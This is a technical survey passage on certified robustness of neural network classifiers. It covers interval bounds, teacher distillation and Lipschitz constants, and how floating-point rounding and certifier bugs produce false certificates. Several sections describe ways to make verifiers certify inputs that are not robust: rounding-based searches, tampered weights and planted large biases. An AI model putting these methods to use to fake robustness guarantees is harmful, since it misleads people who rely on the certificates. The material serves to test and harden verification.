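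Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test set, as is usual in the field, but also measured the effect of doing so. Configurations tuned on a held-out fifth of the training images gave clearly worse fronts at 2/255. Training on fewer images may explain part of the difference, but tuning on the test set has probably made published certified accuracies too high. They also treat differences of up to half a percentage point as insignificant, because results vary about that much between random seeds.

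### Learning from robust teachers

Adversarially trained networks can still help as teachers. In De Palma's method, CC-Dist, the teacher and student have the same architecture. The student trains with the CC-IBP loss plus a penalty on the distance between its last hidden layer and the teacher's. The penalty uses both the values of the student's neurons under attack and interval bounds on those neurons.

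AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, combines interval training with training a student network to give an attacked image the same class probabilities that a teacher network gives the original. If the teacher gives two classes 90% and 10%, the student matches it when its logit for the first class exceeds its logit for the second by ln 9, or about 2.2. With ordinary labels, a larger gap in favor of the correct class always lowers the loss.

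The table gives results on CIFAR-10 in the maximum norm. The first four rows are configurations from the fronts of Kaulen and colleagues, and the next two are De Palma's averages over six runs. SortNet is a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the maximum norm.

| Method | Ordinary, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Ordinary, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.2% | 56.0% | 51.0% | 35.4% |
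| CROWN-IBP | 76.3% | 60.9% | 52.5% | 34.4% |
| SABR | 82.0% | 64.1% | 54.9% | 35.0% |
| MTL-IBP | 79.9% | 64.5% | 54.2% | 35.3% |
| CC-IBP | 79.8% | 63.5% | 54.1% | 34.9% |
| CC-Dist (teacher) | 81.6% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 35.1% |
| AD-CERT (teacher) | 79.2% | 65.1% | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| SortNet | 67.7% | 56.9% | 54.8% | 40.4% |

At 2/255, adding the teacher improved both accuracies of CC-IBP in De Palma's experiments, which otherwise used the same setup. But a well-tuned SABR, without a teacher, does about as well as CC-Dist, so the advantage might shrink if every method were tuned equally. Melis and colleagues' comparison has a similar weakness. They trained CC-Dist with a different teacher and settings chosen for AD-CERT, and certified only 59.8% of images, against 64.6% for De Palma's best-known run. They acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap.

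De Palma's teacher for 2/255 had an ordinary accuracy of 88.2% and withstood attacks on 73.3% of images. The verifier certified only 1.2% of the first 500 images for the teacher, but 64.4% for the student. The teacher may well be robust on many more images, but the verifier couldn't prove it within the ten minutes allowed for each.

### The gap to adversarial training

In 2023, certified training looked much worse than adversarial training when De Bartolomeis and colleagues compared the two using the same attacks. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training was ahead by up to 25 percentage points in ordinary accuracy and up to 15 in accuracy under attack. On TinyImageNet, the gaps reached 35 and 20 points. The exception was MNIST in the maximum norm, where the best certified method withstood attacks slightly better.

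The gap widened as the budget grew and, on artificial data, as the distance between classes shrank. De Bartolomeis and colleagues attribute this to unstable neurons, where the relaxations are loosest.

Their comparison didn't include the mixed losses, which have since narrowed the gap at small perturbation budgets. De Palma's student trails its teacher by about 7 points in ordinary accuracy and 3 points in accuracy under attack at 2/255, and by 23 and 5 points at 8/255.

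### What intervals cannot prove

Some of the difficulty is inherent in intervals. For example, the score 1 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) is positive between −1 and 1, so the margin at x = 0 is 1. For a budget of r, the interval bound is computed as if both neurons could output r at once, although only one of them can be active. The lower bound on the score is therefore 1 − 2r, and the certified radius is 0.5.

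Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that this problem is general. For any network that classifies just three points, there is a true robustness property of those points that interval analysis cannot prove. They prove a stronger result for networks with one hidden layer. For any radius α below 1, there is a set of about 1/α points, all at least distance 2 apart, that no such network can classify with an interval certificate of radius α. A robust classifier for these points exists, since the balls of radius α around them don't overlap.

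Jovanović and colleagues cite a 2020 theorem by Baader and colleagues, which shows that networks with interval certificates can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This is compatible with the three-point theorem, which implies that no network makes interval analysis complete, because for any fixed network there is a property that the intervals miss. In the approximation theorem, we can choose the network to suit the function and the required precision, and it can have more layers. The limits therefore don't rule out useful certificates from deeper networks.

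### A case with text

Text needs a different perturbation set, because words have no brightness to change. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) defines perturbations on embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a network. One of its perturbation sets allows every entry of every embedding to change by up to ε. Another uses, for each word, the smallest box containing the embeddings of that word and up to eight near-synonyms. At full size, these boxes cover every combination of these substitutions in the text, along with many embeddings that belong to no word.

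Their networks read a text one word at a time and update a running state. In the simplest case, each state entry is multiplied by a factor a between 0 and 1, and the new word adds a term with half-width u. The half-width of the state approaches u/(1 − a). With a = 0.9 and u = 0.01, it never exceeds 0.1, however long the text is. This makes it possible to certify a document preceded by any number of copies of a perturbed passage.

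Intervals fail if the update also rotates the state. In one of Xie and Alanwar's examples, each update shrinks the state by 15%, but the box around it grows by a factor approaching 1.2 per word because it has to contain a rotated box. After 50 words, the box's half-width is over 20,000 times the original perturbation.

On one task, small networks of a type called minGRU had ordinary accuracy above 80% for every random seed when trained with the certificate for repeated passages as part of the loss. The share of documents certified for any number of copies of the added passage was within a few percentage points of the share certified with no added passage. The same loss worked less well for Mamba, a related architecture, whose accuracy was below 78% on two of three seeds.

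### Per-input bounds or a global constant

For a Euclidean budget, a global Lipschitz constant is usually the better choice. Interval bounds enclose the perturbation set in boxes, and the corners of a box around a Euclidean ball in 3,072 dimensions are 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface. De Palma also considers Lipschitz methods most effective in the Euclidean norm.

In the maximum norm, the better method depends on the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, the mixed losses certify about 8 percentage points more images than SortNet at 2/255. At 8/255, SortNet certifies about 5 points more than the best ReLU network, so bounding the Lipschitz constant in the maximum norm is worth trying first at that budget.

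A global Lipschitz constant also scales better to large networks. Most per-input results come from a seven-layer convolutional network. De Palma's largest experiment used ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels and certified 14.1% of them at a perturbation size of 1/255, while Lipschitz training has been used on ImageNet networks with up to 2 billion parameters. The accuracies aren't comparable because the norms and perturbation sizes differ.

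The computation needed to certify each new input may determine which method to use. A global constant gives a certified radius after one run of the network. Interval bounds need roughly two matrix products per layer instead of one, and hold only for the chosen budget. Networks trained with mixed losses usually need a complete verifier, which in De Palma's experiments took an average of about 11 seconds per CIFAR-10 image at 2/255 and 1 second at 8/255.

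The ranking of training methods can change when certification doesn't use a complete verifier. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published configurations for a perturbation budget of 2/255 and certified them with CROWN alone. Plain IBP certified 53.2% of images and MTL-IBP certified 50.1%, compared with the 63.2% that the original paper reported for MTL-IBP using complete verification. Plain IBP is therefore a reasonable choice for a system that has to certify inputs as they arrive, though its ordinary accuracy was 67.4%, against 80.0% for MTL-IBP. If certification happens only once, on a test set before deployment, the mixed losses are better at 2/255.

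## Checking that a certificate holds on the deployed network

The certificates described so far assume exact arithmetic on real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits. A deployed network rounds after nearly every addition and multiplication, so it computes a slightly different function from the one in the proof. The program that computes the certificate may also round, and it can have bugs.

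The common 32-bit format float32 keeps 24 binary digits, so one operation has a relative error of at most 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 in 100 million. Such errors matter when large numbers cancel. In exact arithmetic, the small network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1/2 has a score of 1/2 for every x ≥ 1. But just above 16,777,216, float32 can represent only even whole numbers. At x = 16,777,218, x − 1 rounds down and the computed score is 1.5. At x = 16,777,220, x − 1 rounds up to x, the two neurons cancel, and the computed score is −1/2. The computed score changes sign over a distance of 2, although the exact robustness margin is over 16 million.

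### Fooling an exact verifier

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding to find adversarial examples that a complete verifier had ruled out. The verifier was MIPVerify, the mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues, and the networks were small convolutional ones trained on attacked images. The search had three steps:

- Dim a test image until the verifier can only just prove it robust.
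- Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the true class's lead closest to zero.
- Repeatedly add random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel, keeping those that reduce the lead, until rounding tips the answer.

Tests of 32 images from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10 on five convolution routines produced adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases. The results depended on the routine, even though the weights were the same. The Winograd algorithm, which is faster but less accurate, had adversarial examples in 32 of its 64 cases, while the other four routines had them in 8 to 18 cases each.

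These images were made to be at the edge of what the verifier could prove, so ordinary certified images would fail far less often. CROWN, whose bounds are looser, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed ones. The looser bounds left a margin for rounding errors, but that margin doesn't protect against someone who can choose the weights. Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN's proof was false on all five routines.

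A safety gap, such as requiring a minimum lead or verifying a budget of 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999, has to exceed a proven bound on the rounding error. Jia and Rinard warn that an arbitrary gap guarantees nothing, because a network's scores, and the rounding errors in them, can be scaled up by any factor.

The verifier can also use exact fractions, or round every lower limit down and every upper limit up. A third option is to restrict the network's weights and activations to coarse grids of values. If all weights are multiples of 0.1 and all activations are multiples of 0.05, every exact weighted sum is a multiple of 0.005. If the computed sum is off by less than 0.0025, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 0.005 recovers the exact value.

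### Bugs in a certifier, and a verified replacement

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the published implementation of GloRo, the training method with an extra "not certified" class:

- When the code rescales a vector to length 1, it adds 10⁻⁹ to the length to avoid dividing by zero. In layers with very small weights, this makes the computed spectral norm too low.
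- If several classes tie for the highest score, the code ignores all of them when it looks for the closest rival. It therefore certifies an output whose scores are all equal, for any budget, although the input lies exactly on the decision boundary.
- If the weights are close to the smallest number float32 can represent normally, about 10⁻³⁸, rounding gives a Lipschitz constant of zero and the code certifies everything.

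Only the third flaw comes from rounding. To demonstrate the first, Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary MNIST network with 98.45% accuracy. They repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last, which has no meaningful effect on the network's Lipschitz constant. The GloRo code then reported a certified robust accuracy of 98.42% at a Euclidean budget of 1.58. But they found adversarial examples within that budget for 8,682 of the certified images, so the true robust accuracy on the 10,000 test images was at most about 13%.

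The replacement certifier is written in Dafny, a programming language whose verifier checks code against a formal specification. For each pair of classes, the certifier computes an upper bound on how fast the difference between their scores can change as the input changes. This bound is the product of the spectral norms of all layers but the last, times the length of the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. The certifier certifies an output if the top class's score exceeds every other class's score by more than the corresponding bound times the perturbation budget. The Dafny proof shows that the bounds are never too low and that every input within the budget of a certified input gets the same classification.

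The certifier uses exact fractions, so rounding errors in its own arithmetic can't invalidate the result. The proof takes a few standard facts of linear algebra as axioms and assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic. The proof covers only fully connected ReLU networks without biases.

On a 2021 laptop, computing the bounds took 17 minutes for an MNIST network with 8 hidden layers of 128 neurons. It took about 20 minutes for a Fashion-MNIST network with 1,664 hidden neurons, and 19 hours for a CIFAR-10 network with 1,536 hidden neurons, because CIFAR-10 images have many more values. This computation runs once per network, and each output then takes about 8 milliseconds. The CIFAR-10 network has about 1.8 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as the largest LipNeXt network.

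On these three networks, the verified certifier's certified robust accuracy was at most 0.22 percentage points below the GloRo code's, so the flaws seem to matter little for networks that nobody has tampered with.

### Bounding the spectral norm from the right side

The certified radius is the score margin divided by a multiple of L, so an estimate of L that is too low makes the radius too large. The power method, a common way to compute the spectral norm of a matrix M, underestimates it. The method starts from a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, and uses ‖Mv‖/‖v‖ as its estimate. The spectral norm is the largest value this ratio can take, so the estimate approaches it from below.

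The matrix M with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has singular values 3 and 1. Starting power iteration from v = (1, 0) gives Mv = (2, 1), so the estimate of the largest singular value, ‖Mv‖/‖v‖, is √5, or about 2.236. MᵀM has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), so the next v is (5, 4). Then Mv is (14, 13) and the estimate is about 2.984.

Gram iteration works on the matrix instead of a vector. It starts from the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is at least as large as the spectral norm, which is the largest singular value. For M, whose singular values are 3 and 1, this bound is √10, or 3.162. The Gram matrix MᵀM has singular values 9 and 1 and a Frobenius norm of √82, or 9.055. Its spectral norm is the square of M's, so the new bound is √9.055, or 3.009. Each further step squares the singular values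 again, so the largest soon dominates the sum.

| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.00006 |

Using 2.236 instead of 3 would make a certified radius 34% too large, while using 3.162 would make it 5% too small, which is safe. Such errors also compound across layers. If the power method starts from (1, −1), it gives an estimate of 1 at every step, because M leaves that vector unchanged. A random start is very unlikely to lie exactly in such a direction, but no number of steps guarantees that the estimate is an upper bound.

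Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, prove that Gram iteration gives an upper bound on the spectral norm at every step and converges quadratically, so each step roughly doubles the number of correct digits. They also adapt it to convolutions. The method rescales the matrix at each step because the entries grow very quickly. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) points out that the result is an upper bound only if the program undoes this rescaling at the end.

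Gram iteration can also suffer from rounding errors. Tobler and colleagues avoid them by using exact fractions, truncating each entry to 16 decimal places and adding a bound on the truncation error. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, runs the iteration in float64, with 53 bits of precision, and adds a proven bound on the rounding error. This takes 19.5 seconds for the CIFAR-10 network that took 19 hours before, and the bounds are practically the same.

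### When the network itself rounds

Even an exact certifier's result applies to a network computed without rounding. The radius certified by a Lipschitz bound is usually well below the true margin, so it might still hold despite rounding errors. Murray tested this on the three networks that Tobler and colleagues had certified.

Murray searched along lines that cross the decision boundary and found false certificates, where a differently classified input lay within the certified distance. In float32, though, these distances were only about 0.00000004 to 0.000002. Murray also attacked every certified test image at the usual budgets, between 0.141 and 0.3, and found no false certificates.

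Someone who controls the weights can create false certificates at those budgets. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network, then cancelled the effect with a bias in the output layer. With exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and biases don't affect the Lipschitz constant. In float32, cancelling the large numbers leaves rounding errors, as in the small network at x = 16,777,220. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of the 9,549 certified images had a differently classified image within the budget of 0.3. Similar changes to the other two networks gave 204 and 370 false certificates.

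A larger Lipschitz constant can't fix this, because rounding can move the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray's solution is a safety gap with a proven size. The computed lead over each rival must exceed

L · ε + E₀ + E₁,

where L bounds how fast the exact lead can change, E₀ bounds the rounding error in the lead at the nominal input, and E₁ bounds it at every input within the budget. Each layer multiplies the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm and adds a new error proportional to the size of its inputs. The check also confirms that no number can overflow. It rejected every false certificate that Murray had found.

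| Data | Ordinary accuracy | Certified, ignoring rounding | Certified, with rounding | With float64 measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.40% | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.10% | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 57.74% | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network in float64 and used the measurements to tighten the error bounds. The large drop on CIFAR-10 is probably due to bounds that are too loose, because the attacks on that network's certified test images had all failed. Murray checked the theory in the proof assistant Rocq, but the certifier is an unverified Python program.

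### Training in reduced precision

Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only 8 significant binary digits, so its rounding errors are much larger than those of float32. As Brau and colleagues point out, whether the Lipschitz constant is valid then depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, including training.

The rotation matrix with rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) preserves all lengths. In bfloat16, 0.6 becomes 0.6016 and 0.8 becomes 0.8008, so the stored matrix stretches every vector by 0.16%. Across 32 such layers, the product of the spectral norms is 1.05, and a certificate that assumes L = 1 gives radii 5% too large. Resetting the weights to the nearest orthogonal matrix, as LipNeXt does after every epoch, doesn't help if the program then rounds them again. It's safer to convert the weights to the format used in deployment, compute upper bounds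 on their spectral norms in float64, and divide the radii by the product of those bounds.

This corrects the Lipschitz constant but not the rounding errors made when the network runs. With float16, which keeps 11 binary digits, Murray found false certificates at distances of up to 0.009, and the check with proven error bounds certified nothing. Many accelerators add up 16-bit products in 32-bit precision, which should reduce the error, but the check doesn't model this yet.

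### Checks before accepting a result

The checks below start with the ones that need the least computation.

The first check is that the training, the certificate and the attacks all use the same norm, input scaling and budget. Many networks divide pixel values by their standard deviation before the first layer. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a certified radius of 0.1 for the rescaled input covers a change of only 0.025 in the original pixels. Switching the pixel range from 0–1 to 0–255, adjusting the first layer to match, and multiplying the budget by 255 should leave certified accuracy unchanged. If it changes, there is a mistake in the units.

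The next step is to recompute the upper bound on L from the final weights. More Gram iterations should raise certified accuracy slightly until it levels off. If accuracy falls with more iterations, the program is probably using the power method and started with too low an estimate. Halving one layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights should leave the certificates unchanged. In the GloRo code, repeating this change made the computed L collapse. The computed L is also too low if any two inputs have scores that differ by more than L times the distance between them.

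The next step is to attack the certified inputs, using the deployed program and not a copy in higher precision. One successful attack refutes the certificate if the altered input is within the budget when the distance is computed exactly. Over a whole test set, certified accuracy above the accuracy under attack is a clear sign of failure, because a valid certified radius can't exceed the distance of a successful attack. The MNIST network of Tobler and colleagues passed this check, with 95.74% of the images certified and about 97.5% withstanding the attacks. Another useful test is an input with tied scores, which should never get a certificate.

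A complete verifier can find adversarial examples that attacks miss, but it takes longer, so it is best used on a random sample of certified inputs. If it returns an adversarial example and the deployed network's answer changes on that example, the certificate is false. An unchanged answer points to an error in the verifier or a difference in rounding. A timeout neither confirms nor refutes the certificate. A verifier that handles only the maximum norm can still test a Euclidean budget if the budget is divided by the square root of the number of input dimensions, which turns 0.3 into 0.0107 for MNIST. Any adversarial example it finds is then also within the Euclidean budget, but a proof covers only some of the changes that budget allows. Murray notes that most verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, assume exact arithmetic, so agreement between them doesn't rule out rounding errors.

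Evaluations should report ordinary accuracy beside certified robust accuracy, and count only correct answers in the latter. On HIGGS, a two-class particle physics data set, Murray's network was 71.91% accurate, but the exact-arithmetic check certified 82.88% of its answers. Only 62.69% were both certified and correct, so about a fifth of the answers were certified but wrong. A published "certified" figure that is higher than the ordinary accuracy must include such cases.
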